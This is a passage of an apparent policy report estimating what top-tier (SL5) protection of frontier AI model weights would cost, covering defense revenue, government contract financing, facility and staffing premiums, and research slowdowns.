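Anthropic's past decisions also suggest it can do without sums of this size. In the February statement, Amodei said the company had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It then risked a similar amount of defense revenue, and possibly billions in other sales, by refusing the department's terms. By October it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

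### A range for one lab's yearly defense revenue

The table shows three estimates of one lab's annual revenue from US defense work. The percentages use the latest totals, $50 billion for OpenAI and $81 billion for Anthropic.

| Estimate | Yearly defense revenue | Evidence | Share of OpenAI's revenue | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $5 million | OpenAI's recorded obligations under its 2025 agreement and its Cyber Command agreement | 0.01% | 0.006% |
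| Middle | $150 million | Anthropic's sworn figure for existing and expected Defense Department contracts | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| High | $500 million | Anthropic's sworn figure for expected recurring revenue from the whole public sector | 1% | 0.6% |

The low estimate is almost certainly too low for a lab that the department relies on, because it leaves out sales through other companies and any payments for classified work missing from public records. It could be about right for a lab that gives its products away in the hope of later orders.

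The middle estimate includes contracts that Anthropic had not yet signed, so it overstates what the company was receiving. But it may leave out some purchases by defense contractors. Rao's forecast of "hundreds of millions" would support a somewhat larger number, but it was for a company with an unusually strong position on classified networks, and the department has since divided the work among more suppliers.

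The high estimate counts all revenue from civilian agencies as military revenue, which makes it generous for 2026. But a lab could pass that $500 million a year before the end of 2029 if military use of AI grows as quickly as commercial use has. Ramasamy said Anthropic had projected that its public-sector business would grow to multiple billions of dollars over the next five years. The unnamed insiders in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) spoke of tens of billions in direct and indirect contracts "in the coming years". Neither forecast gives defense revenue for a single year, and the insiders' is especially hard to use because it combines Anthropic's own contracts with business it might lose elsewhere.

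## How much of a contract dollar could be spent on security

A lab spends part of its defense revenue on delivering the work, but some of that revenue can still fund security in three ways. The Defense Department can order security and pay for it like any other product. On some contracts, the lab can bill the government for a share of its general security budget. The lab can also sell the department something else and spend the profit on security. Ordering security would put the most money into it, but there is no public sign that the department has done this with a frontier lab.

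### Ordering security directly

When the Defense Department pays a lab specifically for security, the whole payment apart from the lab's profit goes to security. Suppose the department wants a model kept in a building that could withstand a foreign intelligence service. Officials write the requirement into the agreement, the lab quotes a price, and the department obligates the money. The department pays once the lab has built the protection and inspectors have accepted it.

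OTAs give officials plenty of room to fund security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, officials can include, change or leave out many clauses required in ordinary contracts, including those on payments and audits. A data center that tests SL5 designs could plausibly count as a prototype, though officials would have to explain what the military gained from it.

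The department could also add security to the 2025 agreements, as it has already added other deliverables.

Deciding which copies of the weights to protect is harder. The department would naturally want to protect the copy that handles military secrets, but the lab keeps other copies on the servers where it trains models and serves commercial customers. A thief would go after the least protected copy, so an order that covered only the military's servers might do little to stop a theft. If the order covered all the lab's systems, the government would be paying for protection that mostly benefits a private business. Officials could justify that by the harm a rival state could do with the weights, but they would be buying national security in general rather than an AI service.

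Any money the department paid for such an order should count in full toward the cost of SL5, because subtracting it as a cost of delivering the work would leave out money spent on security.

### Billing a share of the security budget

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs, usually plus a fee. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 31.2* (2026) requires an allowable cost to be reasonable, belong at least partly to the contract, follow the applicable accounting standards, fit the contract's terms, and stay within the limits on particular kinds of spending.

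Ordinary security costs should meet these conditions. The regulation specifically allows guards' wages, uniforms and equipment, the depreciation of protective assets, and the expense of meeting military requirements. A cost can be allowable even if the regulation does not name it, so a lab could make a case for software security too.

The cost of SL5 might be harder to justify as reasonable. A cost is reasonable if a prudent person in a competitive business would spend that much, and if an official challenges it, the company has to prove that it meets this test. An official could point out that rival labs use only roughly SL3. The lab could answer that the test also includes a company's responsibilities to the government and the public, and that a prudent owner would spend heavily to protect something so valuable. It will be uncertain which argument would succeed until a lab submits such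 a bill.

Even if officials accept the whole security budget as reasonable, the government pays only its share. When a cost benefits both government and commercial work, the company has to divide it in proportion to the benefit. Suppose a lab has $10 billion a year in direct costs, of which $200 million, or 2 percent, is for government work. It also spends $500 million a year on security for the whole company. That comes to 5 cents of security for every dollar of direct costs, so the lab can bill the government $10 million and has to cover the other $490 million itself.

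Anthropic would recover only another $10 million if it doubled its security budget to $1 billion. The 2 percent share is also generous. If government work made up 0.6 percent of the company's costs, matching the high estimate of government work's share of revenue, the company could recover $3 million of a $500 million security budget.

A lab can bill the full cost of security it buys specifically for a government contract, such as guards for a building used only for classified work. But it cannot also include guards hired for the same purpose in the shared costs it bills to that contract. Whether the government orders a dedicated building or the lab charges the government for one, the building does not protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere.

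Contract reimbursement is a poor way to finance construction because the lab would have to pay for a secure building at the start and recover the cost gradually through depreciation, for as long as the department kept buying. The lab could not bill the interest on a construction loan, although the regulation has a separate allowance for the cost of money. Spending before the contract qualifies only if the lab incurred it because of the negotiations and needed it to meet the delivery schedule. A lab that built an SL5 facility in the hope of future military orders would probably fail that test.

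### The department's answer on CMMC costs

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how the Department of War has responded when contractors asked it to pay for security. CMMC checks that contractors protect sensitive but unclassified government information. Its highest level has 110 baseline requirements plus 24 based on a standard for resisting advanced attackers. The program does not cover classified systems, according to the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and it is meant to protect the government's information, not a company's model weights.

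Contractors who commented on the program asked for grants, tax credits and direct reimbursement. In its replies, the department declined to address subsidies or how companies would recover the cost of assessments, because both were outside the scope of the rule (Federal Register, 2024). It had not changed the rules on allowable costs, and it wrote that the cost of handling sensitive information "needs to be built into each organization's business model". A year later, in the rule that brought CMMC into defense contracts, the department again treated questions about billing and allowable costs as out of scope (Federal Register, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*, 2025).

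The program's early message sounded more generous. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, quotes a statement that certification would be "an allowable, reimbursable cost". The two positions are compatible because a company with a cost-reimbursement contract can still bill the government's share of its certification costs, while a company selling at a fixed price has to raise the price or accept a lower profit. The department did not promise a separate fund for security in either case.

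The department also left the cost of existing security requirements out of its estimates, because they had applied to contractors since 2017. Some commenters objected that these costs were far larger than the cost of certification. If a lab asked for help paying for weight security, the department might similarly treat it as an expense the lab would have anyway, because the lab already has strong commercial reasons to protect its models.

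A company that handled only about 30 sensitive documents in three years told the department it did not think the expense was justified. The department replied that protecting one document takes the same measures as protecting many. AI labs face a similar problem, because defending model weights costs about the same whether the military provides 1 percent of a lab's revenue or 50 percent. But the government's share of a company-wide security bill depends on how much of the company's work it buys.

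In July 2026 the department suspended the next phase of CMMC, which would have expanded the use of outside assessments from November. It blamed prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors, according to Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of more than $7 billion for small businesses to comply. Officials had to remove outside certification requirements even from existing contracts, but contractors still had to meet the underlying security standard and assess themselves. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes to the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

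So when security checks became too expensive for suppliers, the department cut back the checks instead of paying for them. This is only a loose precedent for frontier labs, which are much richer than small parts makers and have more valuable secrets. Program managers can still require extra cybersecurity protections where law and regulation permit, under the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, which put the suspension into effect. A program manager could add a requirement to protect model weights, but would need a budget to pay for it.

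### Spending the profit

A lab that sells at a fixed price can spend whatever remains after its costs as it likes. Estimates of that remainder usually start with gross margin, the share of a sale left after the direct cost of delivering it. For an AI company, much of that cost is the computing power that runs the model for customers. The Information reported in January 2026 that Anthropic expected a gross margin of about 40 percent for 2025.

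At a 40 percent margin, the $150 million a year that Anthropic expected from Defense Department contracts would leave $60 million after $90 million in direct costs. Margins can change quickly as models become cheaper to run and prices fall. At a 70 percent margin, closer to an established software company's, the same sales would leave $105 million.

At the lower margin, even $60 million is an upper limit, because gross profit also has to help pay for research, training new models, sales staff and offices. A lab that put all its defense profit into security would have to cover those costs from its other customers. A lab with a very large commercial business could do this, since it would have trained its models anyway and a military sale adds little to that cost. But it could also pay for security out of its commercial profits, so the spending would not depend on the defense contract.

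Custom models and field engineers may also make defense work less profitable than ordinary sales, and a lab that sells to the government at a token price has no margin to spend on security. The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not allow the lab to bill that loss to another government contract.

The amounts recorded under the 2025 agreements would leave little to spend on security. A 40 percent margin on $1,999,998 is about $800,000, enough to pay a few experienced security engineers for a year. The companies agreed to do so much work that the true margin could easily have been negative.

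### What the labs' agreements allow

The 2025 agreements do not let the labs bill the government for a share of their security budgets. Each is a fixed-amount OTA, and payments under such an agreement do not depend on the company's cost records, according to a Department of Defense (2017) guide. If OpenAI doubled its security spending, its payment would stay the same. A lab could include some security costs in its initial price, but the identical opening sums suggest that the department did not set these awards that way.

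Other OTAs work differently. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, explains in its *Contracting Cone* guide that an OTA can have a fixed price, pay according to spending, or combine the two. The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not govern OTAs, so a lab and the department could share security costs on any terms they agreed to.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation covers ordinary purchases of commercial software, but its rules on allowable costs usually do not affect the price. Under *31.000 Scope of part*, those rules apply when officials analyze the seller's costs to set a price, or when a contract clause requires them. An agency that buys AI licenses at a list price normally has no reason to analyze costs or include such a clause. The rules can apply in exceptional cases, such as calculating what the government owes after it ends a contract early, but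 these cases do not provide a regular source of money for security.

| Type of deal | Can the department order security? | Can the lab bill a share of its security budget? | Can the lab spend its profit on security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-amount prototype OTA | Yes, if both sides agree to add it | No | Yes, if the price exceeds the cost |
| OTA that pays according to spending | Yes | Yes, if the agreement provides for it | Yes, from any fee |
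| Cost-reimbursement contract | Yes | Yes, in proportion to the benefit | Yes, from the fee |
| Commercial software purchase | Only as an addition to the standard product | Normally no | Yes |

When a lab sells through a company such as Palantir at a commercial price, it again has only its profit to spend on security. Gross margin is therefore the best estimate of the money available from most defense revenue. Adding a separate overhead payment for the same sale would count the same money twice, because the revenue already includes any security cost the lab built into its price.

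### The CIA's cloud contract with Amazon

The US government has paid a technology company for highly secure computing before. In 2013 the CIA hired Amazon Web Services to provide a cloud for the intelligence agencies. Federal Computer Week reported that the contract was worth up to $600 million over ten years. That is an average of $60 million a year if the agencies spent the full amount.

Frank Konkel, in The Atlantic in 2014, described the result as a public cloud built on private premises. Amazon installed a version of its commercial service inside the intelligence agencies' protected environment, and the agencies paid for what they used. This pricing suggests that Amazon bought much of the equipment upfront and recovered the cost through usage charges. The government probably paid part of the cost of the site and its protection, since the cloud sat behind the government's defenses.

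Amazon could afford to wait for its money because it had good reason to expect steady use. The cloud was for all 17 intelligence agencies, which had large amounts of classified data that they could not put on the public internet. The agencies needed the security themselves, so it was part of the product. The Defense Department's later Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability also buys computing for classified work.

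A lab could sell its models in much the same way, by putting a copy on an isolated network, admitting only vetted staff, and charging the military for usage. This arrangement suits running a finished model fairly well, because the lab can bring in new versions from time to time and does not need its whole research team inside. The government would be paying for a secure place to use AI, as it paid Amazon for a secure place to store and process data.

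Training systems are much harder to isolate. Researchers constantly change the code, start experiments and inspect the results, often across a company's largest chip clusters. Amazon could copy mature software into the CIA's cloud while its engineers kept developing the commercial version outside. A lab that did the same would still have its newest weights outside, on the systems where it trained them.

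The CIA also paid to protect its own data, and Amazon did not have to bring its entire commercial cloud up to the same standard, because the CIA's files were not kept in its ordinary data centers. But a spy who broke into a lab's ordinary training cluster might well find the weights of the military's model, or of the model it was based on.

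## What it would cost to build and run top-tier protection

SL5 protection for a one-gigawatt AI campus would probably add about $1.5 billion a year to what the lab would spend anyway, though it could add as little as $600 million or more than $3 billion. A small secure site that only runs finished models might add $40 million to $150 million a year. These figures rest mostly on assumptions, because no lab has built either kind of site to this standard and some of the necessary equipment does not exist yet.

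### What a lab would have to buy

The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 comes closest to listing what a lab would need to buy. It gives no prices and covers only the measures that take years to arrange. A complete budget would also have to include most of the ordinary controls found in existing high-security systems.

The most disruptive item is an isolated network where researchers would train and run their most sensitive models. The computers that handle the weights would sit in a more tightly controlled part of it, called a Weight Enclave, and a hardware device would cap how fast data could leave the enclave. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobits per second, a thief who took over the whole connection would need about five years to get the weights out. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the results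 researchers need to send out of the enclave.

The device is probably cheap. The larger cost is duplicating what researchers normally get from the internet or the company's ordinary systems, such as code libraries, development tools and records. Employees who use the network from an office in San Francisco would need a room there built to the same standard as the data center. Each link between sites would need at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

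For buildings, Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling have to form an unbroken, soundproofed barrier, normally without windows. Shielding keeps the computers' radio signals inside, and special power equipment stops eavesdroppers from learning about the computers' work through the electricity supply. Every entrance has two sets of interlocking doors to control access.

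Racks that hold the weights need their own shielding to cut escaping signals by 100 decibels, or to one ten-billionth of their original power. A gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, at roughly 130 kilowatts each, is about 7,700 racks. At a purely illustrative $100,000 per enclosure, shielding them all would cost $770 million. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether every enclosure needs the full 100 decibels, or whether an enclave needs its own building rather than its own room or rack. These choices could change the price a great deal.

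The lab would also need more secure AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. These would have to block the computer they are plugged into from accessing their memory, encrypt their traffic with other accelerators, and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on the host computer's processor for part of this protection. Commercial chipmakers also don't design against physical attacks. Chipmakers have to add such features before they finalize a design, and developing them takes years, so a lab cannot get a compliant chip today by paying more.

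One possible workaround is to let the chips run only bundles of operations that engineers have checked for leaks. This would take a lot of engineering work but would not require a new chip. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also treats hardware that locks down model weights as something that could be built, not as a finished product.

Staff would be a large recurring cost. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting. Employees at every level would fill out a long background questionnaire modeled on the one for government security clearances, and those with the most access would also be interviewed and closely monitored. The lab would rescreen its most trusted staff every 13 months. Only they could enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times.

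That two-person rule requires a lot of labor. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,800 of them, so staffing one position around the clock takes about five people, and staffing it with a pair takes about ten. A lab can hire these people, but it cannot run the checks on them that a government can. Thiergart and colleagues think labs may need government help, possibly through classified contracts or new legal powers.

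Finally, the lab would have to inspect its equipment and suppliers. Inspectors might X-ray components, analyze their materials and run electrical tests to look for tampering. They would also test a sample of accelerators to check that the security features work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years. Some protections are also generally available only to government contractors, including encryption devices that the National Security Agency (NSA) has certified to a higher standard and access to the government's trusted chip factories.

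| Item | One-time cost | Yearly cost | Can a lab buy it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Duplicate systems, speed limiters, encryption devices | Staff to move code and data in and out | Mostly, but long-distance links may not be safe enough |
| Shielded buildings | Construction | Guards, alarms, inspections | Yes, but construction takes years |
| Shielded racks | Enclosures | Maintenance | Possibly, but the required strength is undecided |
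| Accelerators with new security features | Design work or higher chip prices | Testing each new generation | No |
| Vetted and monitored staff | Setting up the vetting system | Pay, rescreening, monitoring | Partly, and may need government help |
| Supply-chain inspection | Test equipment | Inspectors and supplier reviews | Partly, and some products require government cooperation |
| Screening outside data for hidden attacks | Isolated receiving systems | Reviewers and research | No reliable method exists |

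The last item is on the list because an attacker can hide instructions or poisoned examples in training data the lab brings in. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that labs hold all such data in a separate area until the lab has screened it, but they describe reliable detection as an open research problem.

### The one published price for SL5 facilities

Only one dollar figure for SL5 facilities appears to have been published. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the US government and industry jointly build full-scale SL5 data centers, which would take "tens of billions in funding". It does not break the figure down. The government would own the facilities and run them with private partners, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

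The figure almost certainly covers whole data centers, including the chips, and an ordinary data center of this size already costs tens of billions of dollars. This can be checked against a yearly cost model from Epoch AI, a research group, for a typical one-gigawatt US data center owned by a large cloud company and equipped with Nvidia GB200 NVL72 servers. Epoch AI puts the total cost at $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion a year for the site.

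To add one-time costs to yearly ones, Epoch AI converts each purchase into equal yearly amounts, much as a mortgage does with the price of a house. If *r* is the yearly return that investors expect and *n* is the number of years the asset lasts, the conversion is:

yearly cost = purchase price × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the annual cost is 24% of the price for servers and networking, and 13% for buildings, which last longer. A billion dollars of chips therefore costs $240 million a year, and a billion dollars of construction costs $130 million.

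These factors also work in reverse. Constructing a US data center, excluding servers, cost about $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, equivalent to about $1.5 million a year. Epoch AI's assumptions about power use and prices imply about $0.6 million a year for electricity. That leaves $6.4 million a year, most of it probably for servers and networking. If all of it went to servers and networking, the lab would have paid about $27 million per megawatt for them upfront.

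An ordinary gigawatt campus would then cost up to about $38 billion to build and equip, without any unusual security. Nevo's "tens of billions" could cover one such campus or a few smaller ones. That figure is reasonable for a government paying for the entire facility, but it greatly overstates the extra cost for a lab that was going to build a data center anyway.

Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) develops a design for such a site that divides the system into strictly separated parts. Some of these parts are connected with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most important components behave as intended. RAND argues that companies could build these centers now with proven technologies, but its summary gives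 no cost.

RAND's view is easier to reconcile with the gaps that Thiergart and colleagues found because the site would do so little. It would have limited connections, run fixed software, and admit few people. A lab could use it to answer intelligence analysts' questions with a finished model, but researchers who want to change their code several times a day would find it hard to work there.

There appears to be no published dollar estimate for SL4. Without one, the best approach is to estimate what protection might add to the ordinary costs of a data center and a workforce.

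### The added cost of a secure facility

A 5 percent security premium would add $425 million to Epoch AI's yearly cost figure for a one-gigawatt site. A 10 percent premium would add $850 million, and a 30 percent premium $2.55 billion. These percentages are assumptions, but one can calculate the changes in construction and chip prices that would produce them.

| Premium | Added yearly cost for one gigawatt | What could cause it | Upfront spending in that case |
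|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $425 million | Construction costs 29% more | $3.3 billion |
| 10% | $850 million | Construction costs 58% more | $6.5 billion |
| 30% | $2.55 billion | Construction costs twice as much, and servers and networking cost 17% more | $16 billion |

Construction makes up about a sixth of the yearly cost, so a much more expensive building would have a limited effect on the total. Expensive changes to the chips would matter more. If a chipmaker charged 30 percent extra for accelerators that met the SL5 requirements, that alone could add over 20 percent to the yearly cost of the site.

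At the illustrative price, enclosures for shielded racks would be a small part of the total cost. Their $770 million cost, spread over the life of a building, comes to about $100 million a year, or a little over 1 percent of Epoch AI's total. At five times that price, they would add about 6 percent.

Some of the premium would pay for guards and inspections rather than construction, so the lab would need less money upfront. Building SL5 features into a new site would probably cost less than adding them to an existing one, since contractors would not have to tear out walls around working computers.

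The baseline is uncertain too. Epoch AI's estimate rises to about $13 billion a year if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven, so a 10 percent premium would range from $700 million to $1.3 billion a year. A flat percentage may overstate how much server lifespan affects the premium, because a lab can replace the chips and keep the shielded building.

Labs rent much of their computing, which further complicates the estimate. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic has $637 billion in computing commitments. Its payments to SpaceX alone could reach $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. A 10 percent security premium on those payments would be $3.7 billion a year, more than four times the amount for Epoch AI's single site.

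The lab could limit SL5 to one campus that holds its most sensitive weights and use the rest of its computers for other work. But it would need an owner willing to build that campus. Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, and a landlord is unlikely to spend billions of dollars on shielding for a tenant that could leave so soon. The lab would probably have to sign a longer lease or pay for the improvements itself.

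These premiums do not include computing power that stronger protection might use up, or the cost of slower research.

### The added cost of staff

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) groups safety and security measures into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, which are separate from RAND's scale. The company expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees on security and security-adjacent work to meet the ASL-3 security standard.

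ASL-3 is well below SL5. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover a state that develops new methods to attack one company. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against state-level theft, especially if AI began to speed up AI research dramatically, but it did not say what share of its staff that standard would require. The assessment also calls Anthropic's estimate of the resources needed "vague". That criticism is fair because "security-adjacent" could include many engineers who spend only part of their time on security.

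The share also comes from an older version of the policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. A larger company may need a smaller share, because doubling its staff does not double the number of people it needs to design a secure network. Meeting SL5 would raise the share.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If security staff made up 5 to 10 percent of that, they would number 265 to 530. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts personnel costs at $107,000 per worker a month, or about $1.28 million a year. At that average, the security staff would cost $340 million to $680 million a year.

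Security staff may cost less than the average AI lab employee, who might be a highly paid researcher. The average cost may also include stock awards, which do not use cash the way salaries do. If security staff cost half the average, a security team of 5 percent of employees would cost $170 million a year.

Anthropic would have been paying much of this cost already if it had staffed its ASL-3 program as expected. Only the additional staff needed for SL4 or SL5 would be a new cost. No published figure exists for them, so the estimates below rest on a guess that either level would require another 5 to 10 percent of employees. SL5 would probably be closer to the top of that range, and could exceed it if many researchers needed escorts, interviews and close monitoring.

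The cost would also grow with the company. If Anthropic doubled its workforce by 2029 and kept the same staff share and pay, the cost would rise to between $680 million and $1.36 billion a year.

### Comparisons with government security

Three government figures help show whether these estimates are reasonable. The NSA's Utah Data Center, which opened in the early to mid-2010s, cost roughly $1.5 billion to build and has a power supply of about 65 megawatts. That is about $23 million per megawatt, twice the 2026 average for a US commercial data center. Adjusted for general inflation of around 40 percent since then, it is about $32 million per megawatt, nearly three times the commercial average.

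In Epoch AI's model, the difference would add 18 percent to the yearly cost, or about a third after adjusting for inflation. On this evidence, a 30 percent premium is believable for a site built to government standards, and 5 percent looks optimistic.

But security was only one reason for the Utah site's high cost. Small sites usually cost more per megawatt, federal construction is expensive, and the complex included offices and its own support systems. The 65 megawatts also powered cooling and other equipment, so the cost per megawatt of computing was higher than $23 million. A private company building at 15 times the scale could probably spend less per megawatt.

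The US nuclear weapons complex is a better guide to the cost of guards. In the mid-2020s the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the complex, budgeted around $1 billion a year for physical and personnel security at its laboratories and factories, an average of about $125 million for each of the eight main sites. Some of them hold bomb-grade material and have heavily armed guards who train to repel an attack.

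An AI campus would need less firepower than a nuclear site, so $125 million a year is probably a generous estimate for guarding it. That is about 1.5 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost of a gigawatt site, so a premium of 10 or 30 percent would have to come mainly from construction and equipment. The nuclear figure cannot be used to estimate the total cost of SL5 because it excludes most of the nuclear complex's cybersecurity, which has its own budget.

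The government also used to estimate how much private companies spent on protecting classified information. The Information Security Oversight Office's last estimates, which ran to 2017, put the total for all US industry at about $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. More than 10,000 company sites had clearance to do classified work, so the average was on the order of $100,000 per site. Most of these sites had little in common with an AI lab. A typical one might have been a small engineering firm with a locked room, a safe and a part-time security officer.

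Next to these totals, $680 million a year for one lab's additional security staff looks high. Part of the difference is that AI labs pay their employees far more than ordinary defense contractors do. The government also investigates contractors' employees for clearances at its own expense, while a private lab would have to do its own vetting. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt the upper end of the staff estimate and to treat the half-pay figure as a real possibility.

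### Three cases

The cases below combine these estimates. The facility premium covers construction, equipment and gate guards, and the staff figure covers the engineers, vetting teams and other employees the lab would add. All amounts are incremental. The yearly figures already include the upfront spending, spread over the life of the assets, so adding the last column to them would count that spending twice.

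| Case | Low, per year | Middle, per year | High, per year | Upfront spending included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure inference site, 10 megawatts | $40 million | $90 million | $150 million | $160 million to $380 million |
| Lab-wide SL4 program | $170 million | $765 million | $1.1 billion | Up to $3.3 billion |
| SL5 campus, one gigawatt | $600 million | $1.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $3.3 billion to $16 billion |

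The inference site would hold about 77 racks with 5,500 chips, enough to run a frontier model for a limited group of government users. Its ordinary cost would be $85 million a year at Epoch AI's rate. The low and middle estimates add 30 percent, and the high estimate doubles the whole cost, because a small site still needs its own secure entrances, alarms and inspections. All three estimates include 50 staff, enough to keep five pairs on duty around the clock. The low estimate assumes each person costs $300,000 a year, and the others use Anthropic's average of $1.28 million.

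If the lab needed an additional site for government work instead of moving computing it already planned, the $85 million would also be a new cost. These figures leave out the cost of designing the first site. RAND recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, and specialists can take a long time to prove that a component is free of certain flaws. Later sites could reuse that work.

The SL4 program would cover the entire company but mostly use existing types of buildings and chips. The low estimate assumes 5 percent more employees at half the average cost and no extra spending on facilities. The middle estimate assumes the same 5 percent at full average cost, plus a 5 percent premium on one gigawatt of computing. The high estimate includes the same premium but assumes 10 percent more employees at full cost. A lab that stored its weights across several gigawatts would pay more, so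 it would have good reason to reduce the number of copies before buying any equipment.

For the SL5 campus, the low estimate assumes a 5 percent facility premium and the lowest estimate of staff costs. The middle estimate assumes a 10 percent premium and a 10 percent increase in employees, and the high estimate raises the premium to 30 percent. The comparison with the Utah Data Center suggests the true cost is more likely above the middle estimate than below it. Even the high estimate could be too low if chipmakers charged one or two customers the full cost of designing new security features.

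The campus would also be harder for a lab to fund than the yearly figures suggest, because the lab would have to spend about $6.5 billion on construction, in the middle case, before it could use the protection. To have the campus ready by the end of 2029, it would have to spend nearly all of that within the next three years, along with up to about $38 billion on the ordinary building and equipment.

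## The cost of slower research and delayed models

If protecting its weights slowed a lab's research by 10 percent, within about two years the lab could be losing more profit each year than the $1.5 billion an SL5 campus might add to its costs. The loss would come from delayed models and lost customers, so it would not appear in any security budget. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues that AI companies find new security measures expensive mainly because the measures slow them down, and less because of staff and equipment.

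### How protection slows researchers

AI research involves a lot of trial and error. A researcher whose training run is going wrong might open a programming session on the cluster, inspect the weights, change a line of code and try again, several times in an afternoon. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming inside a Weight Enclave and allow only code that had passed testing and carried a cryptographic signature. If approval took a day, the researcher would get one attempt a day instead of five or six.

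The ban would affect everyone who needs direct access to the weights, including people who train and adjust models. It would also slow some safety research, because interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, need that access too.

People working elsewhere on the isolated network would also lose time waiting for outside data to be screened. The screening would cover prompts and configuration files as well as training data, and people would review at least a sample of what the automated checks flagged.

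Few employees would be allowed to handle the weights. Each sensitive operation on them would need approval from two people, at least one of whom would have to hold the highest of the five vetting levels. The escort rule would cause delays too, since a chip supplier's technician could not make a repair at night if no escort was on duty.

Customers could not use a model that existed only on the isolated network. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether labs could keep running models at all at SL5. A lab could still sell older models, but if it had to withhold its best one, the lost sales might be the largest cost of protection.

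### Training at a single site

Thiergart and colleagues would require each Weight Enclave to sit in one facility. This would be difficult for labs that spread a training run across several sites. Each site processes different data, calculates how the weights should change, and exchanges these adjustments with the other sites. The adjustments can be as large as the weights themselves, so if the connection out of the enclave were slow enough to stop a thief, one exchange could take years.

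Anything too large for the connection would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. If the sites normally exchanged adjustments once a minute, a daily delivery by van would cut exchanges from 1,440 a day to one. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, might work with daily deliveries, but they call this speculative. They acknowledge that the rule may make training across sites infeasible, and they have not settled whether encryption could make long-distance links safe enough to relax the rule.

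If a lab could not split a training run across several campuses at SL5, the largest model it could train would depend on the size of its largest secure campus. A lab that rents chips in many places might have plenty of computing power in total and still have to train a smaller model or wait for a bigger campus.

### How large the slowdown might be

Thiergart said the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret US government programs "would incur prohibitive productivity costs" for AI labs. Compartmentalization means telling each person only what they need for their task, so a researcher might never learn that a colleague had already solved the same problem. Thiergart also thought government clearances took too long, labs could not replace their many foreign technical staff, and few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center.

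Brundage similarly warns that fewer people would look at each research problem. He thinks a lab could not accept a measure that slowed its research by, say, 50 percent, but that most measures have a much smaller effect. Both want stronger security, which makes their warnings about its drawbacks more credible than the same warnings from an opponent. But the 50 percent is hypothetical, and neither gives a measured slowdown. Anthropic's prototype of its research workflows under extreme security could provide one if the company publishes the results.

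A simple model shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose better models add *G* dollars to a lab's annual revenue every year, and security slows research by a share *s*. After *t* years, the lab is *s* × *t* years behind where it would have been, so:

yearly revenue lost = *G* × *s* × *t*

If *G* is $20 billion, a 10 percent slowdown puts the lab about ten weeks behind after two years and costs it $4 billion a year in revenue. At a 40 percent gross margin, that is $1.6 billion in gross profit. A 50 percent slowdown would put the lab a year behind and cost $20 billion in revenue.

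The assumed $20 billion is modest compared with Anthropic's recent growth. Its annual run rate rose by about $60 billion between March and October 2026, though not all of that came from better models. The formula may also understate the loss, because labs use their models to build the next ones, so a lab that falls behind has weaker research tools. But the formula assumes that rivals don't slow down. If every lab adopted the same protection, much of the commercial loss would disappear.

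### What a late data center costs

Estimates of the cost of delay are better for data centers than for models. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data center with a twelve-year life one year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its total value of roughly $10 billion. A three-month delay would cost about $178 million.

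At full capacity, the data center would bring in nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay postpones about $2.4 billion in revenue. The estimated loss is much smaller, largely because the owner still earns the money later, though it is worth somewhat less by then.

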